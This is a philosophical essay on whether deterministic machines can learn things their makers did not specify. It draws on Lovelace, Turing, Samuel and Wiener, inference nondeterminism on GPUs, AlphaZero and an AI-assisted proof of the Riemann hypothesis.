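# Can a deterministic machine learn more than humans specified?

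## The argument, and what "deterministic" means

A digital computer follows a program, a list of instructions that people wrote. It is deterministic, which means that if it runs the same program twice on the same input, it goes through the same steps and reaches the same result. Computers can also learn. A learning program works through examples and can then do things nobody wrote instructions for, such as recognising a face or translating a sentence. But if the instructions and the input settle the outcome before the machine starts, there seems to be no point at which anything new could enter. Some people conclude that a deterministic computer can only give back what humans put into it, and that a machine that learned more would have to be non-deterministic.

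The worry is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed. In Note G, which the online collection Classics in the History of Psychology reprints, Lovelace warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions whatever to originate anything," she wrote. She wrote that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" and could follow an analysis, but could not anticipate any mathematical truth. But she also expected that arranging known formulas for the engine would throw new light on them. In an earlier note she imagined inventing arbitrary laws and setting the engine to work on them to get results "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she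 rated this as little more than a philosophical amusement.

A century later the physicist Douglas Hartree, a pioneer of computing in Britain, used the same idea to object to the term "electronic brain". He wrote in a letter to *The Times* in November 1946 that these machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do" (quoted in Gonçalves, 2024, *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*). His book *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, published in June 1949, used Lovelace's words as support, but added a qualification that the mathematician Alan Turing quoted at length in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Hartree wrote that Lovelace's remark does not rule out building electronic equipment that will "think for itself", or in which one could set up a conditioned reflex as a basis for learning. He called it "a stimulating and exciting question" whether this was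 possible in principle, but the machines "constructed or projected at the time" did not seem to have the property.

So Hartree left the possibility open, and Turing wanted to pursue it. Gonçalves's *Lady Lovelace's Objection* follows the dispute between the two men from 1946 to 1951. According to *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, the American computer scientist Oliver Selfridge was suggesting by the mid-1950s that learning programs might build up actions their makers had neither programmed nor anticipated.

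There is nothing about chance in Lovelace's remark or in Hartree's. To get from them to a conclusion about non-deterministic machines takes some further premises. Set out in steps, the argument from determinism runs like this:

1. A computer's program and its input fix everything the computer does.
2. Humans supplied both the program and the input.
3. If what humans supplied fixes a result, then humans specified that result.
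4. So if a machine learns something that humans did not specify, the extra must come from non-determinism.

Someone who doubts that machines learn anything of their own will take this argument as proof that ordinary computers never do, while someone impressed by what machines have learned will infer that they must have a hidden source of randomness. Both conclusions depend on steps 1 to 3, so anyone who thinks that a deterministic computer can learn more than people specified has to find the false step among them.

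The premises are worth taking seriously. A person who types 7 × 8 into a calculator has settled the answer before pressing the last key, and nobody thinks the calculator discovered 56. A learning system does many more multiplications, but it is fair to ask why their number should matter. Each step of the argument needs its own test, starting with step 1, whose terms need explaining before anyone can judge it.

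### Programs, inputs, state and weights

The description of the digital computer in Turing's 1950 paper still applies. The machine has a store, which holds information; an executive unit, which carries out single operations such as adding two numbers; and a control, which makes sure the machine follows its instructions correctly and in the right order. The store also holds these instructions, which make up the program. Input is anything that reaches the machine from outside, such as a keystroke, a file or a camera reading. The machine's state is everything in its store at a given moment, together with its place in the program.

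The smallest example in Turing is a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn every second, unless somebody outside holds it still with a lever. A lamp lights when the wheel is in position 3. The whole machine fits in a table:

| | Wheel at 1 | Wheel at 2 | Wheel at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever off | goes to 2 | goes to 3 | goes to 1 |
| Lever on | stays at 1 | stays at 2 | stays at 3 |

Anyone who has the table, the starting position and a record of the lever can work out every later position of the wheel and every flash of the lamp. Calling the machine deterministic means only that its present state and input fix its next state and output. A real computer is deterministic in the same sense but has far more possible states. Turing estimated that the computer then running at Manchester had about 10^50,000.

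A program can stay the same while the machine's state changes a great deal, and Lovelace's notes already contain an example. She worked out how the Analytical Engine could compute the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions in which each depends on the ones before it. Twenty-five operation cards (the engine's instructions) are enough to compute as many as anyone likes, because the engine stores each result on a column of wheels and uses it as data for the next round. The numbers on the columns change as it runs, while the cards stay the same.

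Learning programs work in the same way, except that the stored numbers depend on examples. Suppose a program has to predict how much water will run out of a pipe, in litres a minute, from the number of turns somebody gives the tap. It holds one adjustable number, w, which starts at 0, and it predicts w times the number of turns. After each prediction it reads the true flow from a meter and applies a fixed correction:

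new w = old w + 0.1 × (true flow − predicted flow) × turns

The first reading is one turn and 3 litres. The program predicts 0, which is 3 too low, and w becomes 0.3. The second reading is two turns and 6 litres. The program predicts 0.6, which is 5.4 too low, and w becomes 1.38. After ten rounds of these two readings, w is about 2.99, and the program predicts about 21 litres for seven turns, a case that was not in the readings. If we run exactly the same code on readings from a wider pipe that gives 5 litres per turn, w will settle close to 5.

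Researchers call a number like w a weight, and they call the process of repeatedly correcting it training. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, passes its input through many layers of multiplication and addition, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested image generators with between about 3.5 billion and 34 billion weights. Training usually starts from random weights and, after each small group of examples, adjusts them slightly in the direction that reduces the errors. People write the code for the layers and the correction, and they gather the examples, but they don't write the weights. After training, the makers usually freeze the weights, and customers use the code with those frozen weights, giving their requests as input. Turing had a similar division in mind when he proposed writing a program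 for a child's mind, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and leaving the rest to education.

This makes "program" in the argument ambiguous. If it means the code together with the weights, step 2 is hard to defend, because humans did not directly supply the weights. The argument is stronger if "program" means the code alone and the weights count as state. Step 1 then covers the machine's whole history from the start of training. The code, the starting weights and the examples determine the final weights, which together with a request determine the reply.

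### Senses of "non-deterministic"

The opposite of "deterministic" is harder to pin down, since people use one word for several unrelated things.

In theoretical computer science, a Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and a *nondeterministic Turing machine* is a variant whose rules sometimes permit more than one next move. It accepts an input if at least one of the permitted paths ends in success, so chance plays no part. Suppose the problem is to decide whether some of the numbers 2, 7, 11 and 15 add up to 22. The machine may include or leave out each number, which makes sixteen paths. The path that includes only 7 and 15 succeeds, so the answer is yes. An ordinary deterministic machine can reach the same answer by trying all sixteen paths in turn, but this takes more time, and with forty numbers there would be about a trillion paths.

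A *probabilistic machine* is, in Turing's description, a digital computer with a random element. One of its instructions might be to throw a die and store the result. Such a machine could estimate how much of a huge photograph is red by checking a thousand points picked at random. One run might give 31.2% and the next 30.6%, and both would be good enough for most purposes.

Instead of a real die, programmers usually use a *pseudo-random generator*, a deterministic program that stretches a short starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. A toy version multiplies by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. The seed 1 gives 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3 and so on, and it gives the same sequence every time. This sequence returns to 1 after sixteen steps, but serious generators work with far larger numbers. *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*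 (Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas, 2024) explains that people want such generators because the output is unpredictable in practice, yet a tester can reproduce it exactly. An outside observer normally can't tell whether a machine is deterministic or random. Turing pointed out that a computer that took its choices from the digits of π would give much the same impression as one with a die.

There is also the *irreproducible run*, which is a nuisance rather than a design choice. Computers ordinarily use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a limited number of digits, about sixteen in the common format, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, because 10^20 + 0.1 would need twenty-two digits and the machine rounds the 0.1 away, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering essay from the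 AI company Thinking Machines, gives this example and also reports that eight numbers that should cancel exactly gave 102 different totals when the company's program added them in 10,000 shuffled orders.

Order matters because most AI runs on graphics processors, or GPUs, which split a long sum among many small processors working at once. If the chip adds the partial sums in whatever order they arrive, small timing differences between runs can change the last digits of the total. Each order of addition gives a definite result, but the programmer has not controlled which order the chip uses.

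Finally, a machine can draw on indeterminism in nature itself as *physical randomness*. In a radio talk of May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing suggested making a machine's behaviour depend on something like a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, nothing in a radium atom's earlier state determines when it will decay, and Turing mentioned the physicist Arthur Eddington's view that quantum indeterminacy rules out some predictions even in theory. A roulette wheel, by contrast, is big enough for ordinary mechanics to describe. Ladkin and colleagues give the similar example of a die thrown by a robot hand in a closed room. Given the die's position, speed and spin at release, and the movements of the air, the laws of motion determine which face will come up. The throw is random to spectators only while they lack these data, and if they could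 film the release and send the film to a computer, they would no longer be playing a game of chance.

Not all of these can do what step 4 requires. The nondeterministic Turing machine exists only in mathematics, and a deterministic machine can compute whatever it can, given enough time. A defender of the argument can't use a pseudo-random generator, because a human wrote it and may well have picked the seed, so by steps 1 to 3 its output would count as specified too. That leaves values that reach the machine from the physical world, whether on purpose, as with radium, or by accident, as with the timing of small processors on a chip.

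### Deterministic but unpredictable

A machine can be deterministic even if nobody can predict what it will do. Philosophers have sometimes conflated determinism with predictability, and Karl Popper defined the first in terms of the second in 1982. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Determinism* separates them, on the ground that no intelligence inside a world like ours could have the computing power to predict that world's future, whether or not the future is already settled.

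A deterministic program can be hard to predict for someone who sees only its inputs and outputs. Turing reported that he had set up a small program on the Manchester machine, using only 1,000 units of storage, that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the result for an untried number. The program was as deterministic as the clicking wheel, and Turing could presumably have worked out any output by following his own instructions with pencil and paper. An observer without those instructions could not test every input, because there are about 10^16 sixteen-figure numbers, and at two seconds each they would take more than 600 million years. In the thousand years Turing allowed his imaginary observer, there would be time to test about one number in 630,000.

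Turing was responding to the argument that people cannot be machines because there are no complete laws of human behaviour. He replied that a search for laws can fail even when there are laws to find, and he offered his program as proof. For the same reason, someone who finds no pattern in a computer's replies cannot infer that it chooses them at random.

Having the program does not always help much in predicting its output either. Ladkin and colleagues describe a loop that repeatedly feeds a number through one short formula, then prints 1 or 0 depending on the final number. One well-known formula of this kind replaces x with λx(1 − x), where λ is a constant. When λ is 4, a small difference in the starting value roughly doubles at each step on average, so a discrepancy in the tenth decimal place grows as large as the value itself within about thirty-five steps. No shortcut is known for a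 long run on a real computer, which rounds at every step, so anyone who wants the output has to do the computation or let the machine do it.

A process that isn't deterministic can also be predictable. A casino cannot foresee a single spin of the wheel, but it can forecast its yearly takings rather well. Similarly, a machine that uses radium decay as a source of randomness may behave predictably. Surprise is therefore poor evidence on either side of the argument from determinism, since a fully deterministic machine may still surprise us.

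### Inputs that nobody scripted

Step 1 is about the program and input together, because the program alone does not settle what will happen. For example, the table for the clicking wheel gives the next position for "lever on" and for "lever off", but not when somebody will pull the lever.

Ladkin and colleagues build this into their definition. They propose that a program that keeps running is deterministic if its memory at any stage depends only on its initial memory and the inputs it has received so far. They note that an input value differs from the rest of the program's actions only in not being settled when the program starts. So determinism is conditional. It guarantees that the same inputs would have led to the same states, wherever those inputs come from. A deterministic chess program can play an opponent its makers have never met. The tap program ended with a weight near 3 on one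 pipe and near 5 on another, and its programmer need not have known the width of either.

A defender of the argument could reply that a human decided to connect the meter and so supplied whatever came through it. But a person who opens a window doesn't choose the weather that comes in, and concluding in step 3 that humans specified the result requires something closer to choosing. The defender could also reply that the outside world may be deterministic too, so that the flow of the water was as fixed as the arithmetic. That may be true, but the pipe's bore and the water pressure would then have determined the flow, not a programmer, so a deterministic universe would make step 1 true of everything without adding support for step 2.

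Much of the data that large AI systems train on is text and pictures that people made. The claim that humans supplied the input is far more plausible for this data than for meter readings. Whether supplying an input amounts to specifying what a machine extracts from it is a question about step 3.

### How far step 1 holds of present systems

Turing thought that machines could learn, but he did not dispute step 1. In his 1951 talk he described the behaviour of a programmed computer as "completely determined". Someone who gets two different answers from a chatbot to the same question may wonder whether that is still true.

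The first reason the answers differ is that the service deliberately chooses text at random. A language model, the neural network behind a chatbot, computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the service draws one according to those probabilities. The draw normally uses a pseudo-random generator, so anyone who has the generator's seed can repeat it. The service can instead always take the most probable piece, but engineers find that the answers sometimes differ even then.

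Thinking Machines found that a customer's answer from a language model can depend on how busy the server is. The server handles requests from several customers together, in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. Many engineers had blamed the order in which the chip's small processors finish, but it found that a trained model in use ordinarily computes no sum that depends on that order. The server is deterministic given the full set of requests, but it looks nondeterministic to each customer, who cannot see the other requests.

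The experiments of Conde and colleagues support this for image generators. They ran six models on three types of GPU and compared the picture each model made alone with the one it made in a batch, using the same request and seed. In nearly every case the two differed. Emu3.5 handled a hundred requests in each of two number formats, and none of its batched pictures matched the ones made alone. The effect is not inevitable, since HiDream-O1 gave identical pictures in two of its three formats. Yet whenever they repeated a run exactly, with the same batch and set-up, the picture was identical to the last bit. If chance had been involved, the repeated runs should have produced different pictures.

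Some apparent randomness is actually unrecorded input. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared types of GPU using language models that included the Llama 3.2 family, whose template adds the current date to the hidden instructions before each request. Tests that ran past midnight therefore gave the model different text on different days, which made up to 37.6% of requests diverge between GPUs that otherwise agreed. This looked like a hardware effect until they fixed the date. Other differences did come from the hardware, but these could be removed too. When they fixed the order of addition, the layers that do most of the arithmetic produced identical bits on three generations of chip in every case they tried.

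Training a language model is harder to make deterministic than using one. Thinking Machines note that one operation, common in computing the corrections to a model's weights, runs markedly slower if the chip isn't allowed to add numbers in whatever order they arrive. A developer who prefers speed can end up with a training run that nobody can repeat exactly. Deterministic replacements for such operations exist, and *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) examines the ones in PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks. Repeatable training therefore depends largely on whether developers will accept slower runs.

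Real systems differ from the simple picture in other ways too. Ladkin and colleagues list intermittent hardware faults, databases that keep information between sessions, clocks, messages that arrive at unpredictable times, and race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two processes acts first. Race conditions in the Therac-25 radiation machine killed patients. Most of the items on the list are not chance in any deep sense, because a database is part of the state and a clock reading is an input. Only the faults and the races lie outside the program's logic, and an engineer could reconstruct many of those from a log.

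In most present AI services, the user's request alone does not determine the reply, so step 1 is false if it is about only what the user types. It is very nearly true if it is about the complete record. Hardware faults aside, the code, the weights, the seed, the other requests in the batch, the type of chip and the date together determine what a trained model produces. For training, the record also needs either a fixed order of addition or a log of the order that occurred. The argument from determinism can use this version of step 1. But the longer the list of inputs needed to make step 1 true, the less of it humans supplied in the sense that step 2 requires, since the makers of the system chose neither the other users' requests in the batch nor the traffic on the server.

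## What was specified and what was learned

According to step 3 of the argument from determinism, humans specified every result that follows from what they supplied. Step 2, that they supplied both the program and the input, looks doubtful for machines that read meters or share a server with strangers. Even if humans did supply both, whether step 3 is true depends on what "specified" means, and the word has at least four senses.

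A result is *ordered* if someone wrote it into the program. It is *entailed* if it follows from the program and the input, even if no one has worked it out. It is *foreseen* if someone knew in advance that it would follow, and *intended* if someone wanted it.

With an ordinary thermostat, all four coincide. Its maker built in the rule that the heating comes on below 20 degrees. When the room cools to 17, the rule entails that the heating comes on, which is what the maker expected and the owner wants. But if somebody hangs the thermostat over a hot lamp, the heating will stay off in a freezing room. This follows from the same rule, and a visitor might foresee it, but nobody wants it. Most programming errors also follow from the rules as written, but nobody foresees or wants them.

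A program's output can also be specified in one sense and not in another when the program works correctly. In 1973 Jean Guilloud and Martine Bouyer used a computer to calculate π to a million decimal places in about a day. The millionth digit is a 1. They hadn't typed in that 1 or wanted it in particular; they wanted whatever digit was correct. The 1 followed from their formula and from the definition of π, but nobody knew it until the machine calculated it.

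Step 3 is true by definition if "specified" means entailed. Step 4 then establishes only that a machine isn't deterministic if its results don't follow from its program and input, which nobody disputes. A deterministic machine could still find out things that no human knew. The conclusion that a computer can only give back what people put into it requires "specified" to mean ordered, foreseen or intended, and the digit of π is a counterexample in each of those senses. The argument persuades because it is easy to accept step 3 in the entailed sense and then read the conclusion in one of the others.

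### Turing on orders and their consequences

Lovelace said that the engine can do whatever we know how to order it to perform, and people tend to hear this as saying that it can do *only* that. In his 1951 talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing agreed that a machine can only do what we order it to do, since anything else would be a mechanical fault. But he denied that we need to know what our orders will lead to. A gardener who plants a seed gets a plant without understanding germination. If a program did something interesting that its makers had not anticipated, Turing was inclined to say that the machine had originated something, rather than that "the originality lies entirely with us".

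Although a programmer writes the program and a gardener finds the seed ready-made, people don't automatically know what follows from something they wrote, as Guilloud and Bouyer's program shows. Turing did concede that Lovelace had described very well how people were using computers in 1951. A mathematician planned the whole calculation in advance, like a military operation, and the less doubt there was about what would happen, the better.

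In his 1950 paper, Turing saw that the idea of a learning machine could look paradoxical, because a machine's rules have to describe how it will react whatever happens to it, which seems to leave no way for learning to change them. He answered that those rules never change. Learning changes less ambitious rules, which hold only for a time. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, which sets out how Congress makes laws, while particular laws come and go under it. In the program that predicts the flow from a tap, the correction formula is like the Constitution, and "expect about 3 litres per turn" is like an ordinary law, which the program will replace if somebody connects the tap to a wider pipe.

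The parallel is loose, because the Constitution leaves Congress a choice, while a deterministic learning program and its examples together determine the result. But it does show how someone can write all the permanent rules without knowing the temporary ones. The delegates who drafted the Constitution in 1787 did not know that Congress would later pass laws on air traffic. Turing expected the same of machine learning. He wrote that a programmer ordinarily tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment, but that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it, even if the teacher can predict some of its behaviour.

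### Samuel's case against Wiener

Within ten years, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that played checkers (draughts) and improved with practice. Wiener explains how such a program works in *God and Golem, Inc*, which he finished in 1963. The program scores each legal move by a weighted combination of features of good play, such as the number of pieces, their mobility and their command of the board, and makes the move with the highest score. From time to time it stops playing and reviews its past games to find weights that would have favoured the winning positions. The weights for command, mobility and number of pieces might start in the ratio 9:4:4 and end at 10:3:2.

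The mathematician Norbert Wiener pointed out that a machine that learns from its games keeps changing in ways that depend on the games it has played. It picks up part of its style from its opponents, so tricks that used to beat it may stop working. Two identical copies of the checkers program could end up with different weights and different weaknesses after playing at different clubs.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that people should entirely reject the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. After 10 to 20 hours of play, checkers programs that learned could beat the person who had programmed them, and he thought they showed originality in both their tactics and how they weighted their strategy. Wiener accepted that people could probably come to understand any machine they built, but he worried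 that this might happen long after the machine had acted.

Samuel replied in the journal *Science* that September, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints part of the reply. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions that the machine derives from them by following the programmer's rules. In his view, anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

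Samuel's view deserves to be taken seriously because he had built the machine and lost to it. He had chosen the features, the goal of winning and the procedure for adjusting the weights. The machine learned only by adjusting those weights, and with enough patience he could have done all the arithmetic himself. This raises the question of where anything he had not specified could have come from.

Others have made the same case about neural networks. Robin Hill, a computer scientist, wrote on the Communications of the ACM blog in about 2022 that a network does not want to learn what a zebra looks like. The code compares some numbers and then adds to the weights or subtracts from them. What sounds to us like will in the machine is, for Hill, a product of the human will that came before it. A dialogue in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) applies the idea to SkinVision, a neural network that assesses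 photographs of skin for signs of cancer. When a program prints "Hello World", the programmer is greeting the world, so when SkinVision prints "Malignancy chance = 73%", perhaps the programmer is speaking too. A perverse programmer could have made it print instead that the suspect was guilty of murder.

The SkinVision line contains both specified and learned results. The words "Malignancy chance" are specified, because the programmer typed them. But the programmer has never seen this patient's skin and didn't know the number would be 73. The number follows from the photograph and from weights the network acquired in training. Calling it the programmer's statement would mean crediting the programmer with an opinion about a mole they know nothing about.

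Samuel's own work contains the same division. His 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that the program had learned to play better than Samuel himself. It had started with the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features whose correct weights he called "unknown and unspecified". So Samuel and Wiener hardly disagreed about what had happened. In his reply to Wiener, Samuel counted everything the program derived by his rules as "put in", which is the entailed sense. In the paper, he counted the weights as unspecified because nobody had written them down or knew them.

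Wiener came close to saying this in *God and Golem*. He wrote that in one sense the designer did build the machine's unexpected intelligence into it, but need not have foreseen all its new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, Wiener argued, he should have had no trouble beating his program. This doesn't strictly follow, because a perfect player of noughts and crosses is unbeatable even for someone who can predict its every move. But Samuel's program was clumsy in the endgame, and Samuel, who was no expert at first, could beat it again after some instruction and practice. So when he lost to it, he presumably had not foreseen how it would play.

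Samuel was right about intention, at least as far as the goal goes. The program played to win because he wanted it to. *Intention Is All You Need* (2024) similarly holds that a programmer has to form an intention for a program's behaviour before specifying it. But wanting to win at checkers is different from knowing how to win, and the program worked out part of how to do it. Samuel also offered only two alternatives, magic or an illusory will, and left out the everyday possibility that a person's instructions have consequences the person has not worked out.

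Wiener's view was once closer to Samuel's. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) quotes Wiener's 1952 remark that the dangers of the machine were merely those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel did not change his view, and in 1981 he still thought Wiener's later fears had proved largely unjustified.

### Surprise and the Lovelace test

A sceptic can say that a machine's unforeseen results show only the observer's ignorance. Charles Babbage used to give a demonstration that supports this. His calculating machine would run through a regular series of numbers and then suddenly break the pattern. The change seemed almost miraculous to the audience, but Babbage had set it up beforehand. *Intention Is All You Need* recounts that he used the demonstration to explain real miracles as shifts in a program that God had written.

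In his 1950 reply to Lovelace, Turing wrote that machines surprised him all the time, mainly because he did his own calculations in a hurried and slipshod way. The legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix, in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021), objects that Turing replaced Lovelace's word "originate" with "surprise" and lost her point. Delacroix contrasts his surprises with the 37th move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in a 2016 game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. The move was legal, but no expert had anticipated its value, and experts had to reconsider how they understood the game.

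Step 3 depends on who failed to foresee the result. Babbage's guests did not know what his machine would do next, but Babbage did, so their surprise does not make him any less the author of what it did. The people who failed to foresee move 37, however, included the best players in the world and the program's own makers. The sceptic is right that whether a result was foreseen is a fact about people rather than about the machine. But anyone who claims that humans specified a result, in the sense of foreseeing it, is also making a claim about what those humans knew.

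Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed a stricter standard in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). A machine passes their Lovelace test if it produces an output through a process it can repeat, not a hardware fluke, and its designers cannot use its architecture, knowledge base and core functions to explain how it produced that output. Someone else with the designers' knowledge and resources may attempt the explanation for them. The test therefore rules out surprises that come from a designer's haste.

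Whether the test is too strict depends on what counts as an explanation. If a deterministic machine keeps a complete record, its designers can replay the run and point to every step. If that is enough to explain the output, no deterministic machine could pass, however remarkable its output, and the conclusion of the argument from determinism would be built into the test. Randomness would not help much, because the designers could include the recorded coin flips in the replay, and an accident that the machine can't repeat doesn't count.

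Suppose instead that an explanation has to be something a person can follow, such as the reasons one move is better than another. Then large neural networks often pass, and so might a tangled program that prints rubbish. An unchanged machine could also stop passing because researchers got better at interpreting networks. In any case, the test is about whether designers know *how* a machine got its result, while step 3 in the foreseen sense is about whether they knew *what* the result would be. Guilloud and Bouyer could explain exactly how their program found the millionth digit of π, but they still had to learn the digit from the program.

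### Conclusions already contained in the premises

Deduction is the hardest case for the view that a machine can learn from what it already has. Mathematicians work mostly by deduction and appear to learn a lot from it. But in a valid deduction the conclusion must be true if the premises are, so it rules out nothing that the premises hadn't already ruled out. This seems to imply that nobody can learn anything by deduction. In the 1970s the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called the lack of a good explanation of how people learn from deduction the "scandal of deduction".

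A well-known puzzle shows the problem on a small scale. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The psychologist Keith Stanovich reported in 2009 that more than 80% of people answer that there is no way to tell, because nobody has said whether Anne is married. But if Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is not. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. The answer is yes in both cases, so the premises imply it even though most people who are given them don't work it out.

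Hintikka's solution applied to reasoning about "all" and "some", but still treated the simpler logic of "and", "or" and "not" as uninformative. Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi, in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (2009), find this hard to believe, since even the simpler logic can be extremely laborious. Checking every combination of truth and falsehood takes twice as long with each added statement, and nobody has found a method that is quick in all cases. D'Agostino and Floridi trace the difficulty to steps like the one about Anne, where the reasoner supposes something that the premises don't contain, works out what follows, and then drops the supposition. The more of these suppositions have to be nested inside one another, the harder the conclusion is to reach. Measuring how much the reasoner gains is a separate problem, and the result depends on the measure of information used.

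Turing had already blamed a similar mistake for the belief that machines cannot surprise us. He wrote that people assume a mind that learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences, and so conclude that merely working out consequences has no value.

A large recent example comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In November 2026 the newsletter Understanding AI reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had released a proof on 20 November that he found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. A version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein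 confirmed that one with computer checks too.

The axioms that Lean works from fill less than a page, and they have always entailed the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody knew this before November 2026, even though everyone had the axioms. Most mathematicians expected the hypothesis to be true, and computers had checked trillions of cases without finding an exception, but this did not prove it. The Mertens conjecture, a related claim about whole numbers, also had a great deal of numerical evidence behind it until Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985.

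Alpöge guided the approach until, in words that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude therefore did not work alone, but a person can guide a search without foreseeing what it will find. Turing noted that at each stage of a proof the rules of logic permit a very large number of steps, and that the choice among them separates a brilliant reasoner from "a footling" one. Someone who supplies the rules has not made those choices. If chance played a part, it affected which steps Claude tried, but it could not have made the hypothesis follow from axioms that did not already entail it.

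Learning from examples goes further than deduction. After readings at one and two turns, the tap program predicted about 21 litres for seven turns. Its code and the readings determined that prediction but didn't guarantee that it was true, because the pipe might have reached its limit at five turns. A deterministic program can therefore reach a correct conclusion about the world that its data don't logically imply.

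### AlphaZero

The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and they determine which move is best in every position. Wiener remarked that an omniscient being would find chess as uninteresting as people find noughts and crosses, because it would see all the best moves at once. A child who has just learned the rules already knows perfect chess in the entailed sense, but cannot yet play well.

*A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go Through Self-Play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays all three games. DeepMind supplied the rules, a way of representing the board as grids of numbers, the layout of a neural network, a search procedure and a learning rule. It supplied no human games, openings or values for the pieces. The network started with random weights, and the program then played only against itself.

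For any position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and a number v between −1 and 1 that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. Before each move in training, the program explores 800 continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly, moves that have turned out well so far in the search, and moves it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, it runs the network and uses the resulting estimate to update its ratings of the moves that led there. The moves that the search visits most are usually better than those the network initially rated highest.

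After the game the program uses both the search and the result to correct the network. It changes the weights so as to reduce this quantity:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ s log p + a small penalty for large weights

Here z is the game's result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss). For each move, s is its share of the search's visits and p is the probability the network gave it. If the network estimated 0.1 for a position and the player went on to win, the first term is 0.81, and training raises the estimate. The second term moves the network's probabilities towards the search's choices. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better choices to learn from.

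AlphaZero's chess training lasted about nine hours and 44 million games. After four hours, it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, although it examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. The same method, with the rules changed, also beat the leading programs in Go and in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

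During training, AlphaZero found the twelve openings that human players use most, without being given them, and played each of them often for a while. It also learned patterns of play that were missing from human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted such patterns and showed examples to four grandmasters, who all then did better on further positions of the same kind.

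The noise in AlphaZero's training doesn't support step 4, because the noise is computed. To make AlphaZero try unlikely moves, the program mixes random values into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, three parts network to one part noise. DeepMind's published pseudocode draws these values with a standard routine from NumPy, a software library, and that routine is a pseudo-random generator. By steps 1 to 3, the noise is therefore as specified as the rules of chess. The training run used 5,000 processors to generate games, so differences in timing may well have made it irreproducible, but that was a side effect of making training fast and not part of the method.

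The four senses give different answers for the thermostat, the digit of π, the tap program and AlphaZero:

| Result | Ordered? | Entailed? | Foreseen? | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thermostat turns on the heating at 17 degrees | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A program prints 1 as the millionth decimal of π | No | Yes | Not before 1973 | Only as "the correct digit" |
| The tap program settles near 3 on one pipe and near 5 on another | No | Yes, given the readings | Only by someone who had measured the pipes | Only as "a good prediction" |
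| AlphaZero prefers a move that grandmasters would reject | No | Yes, given the seed and a record of the timing | No | Only as "a winning move" |

The last column needs qualification. DeepMind's researchers wanted AlphaZero to play well, and they might say that they got what they intended. But they could not have said what it would need to learn in order to play well.

### Data that people wrote

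Step 2 of the argument looks much stronger for language models, which train mostly on text that people wrote, than for AlphaZero, which made all its own training games. If a chatbot gives the boiling point of ethanol, it is returning something that one person measured and others wrote down. Much of what language models do is of this kind, and the argument describes it fairly well.

But a collection of writings can support conclusions that none of its writers had reached. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported that blood is abnormally viscous in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation in the fingers and toes. Nobody had connected the two findings. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help such patients, and a clinical trial published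 in 1989 gave the idea some support. Swanson was a person, not a program, but he worked entirely from human-written papers, and no one had specified the connection he found. Humanity could be said to have specified it collectively, but only in the entailed sense, meaning that it followed from what various people had written.

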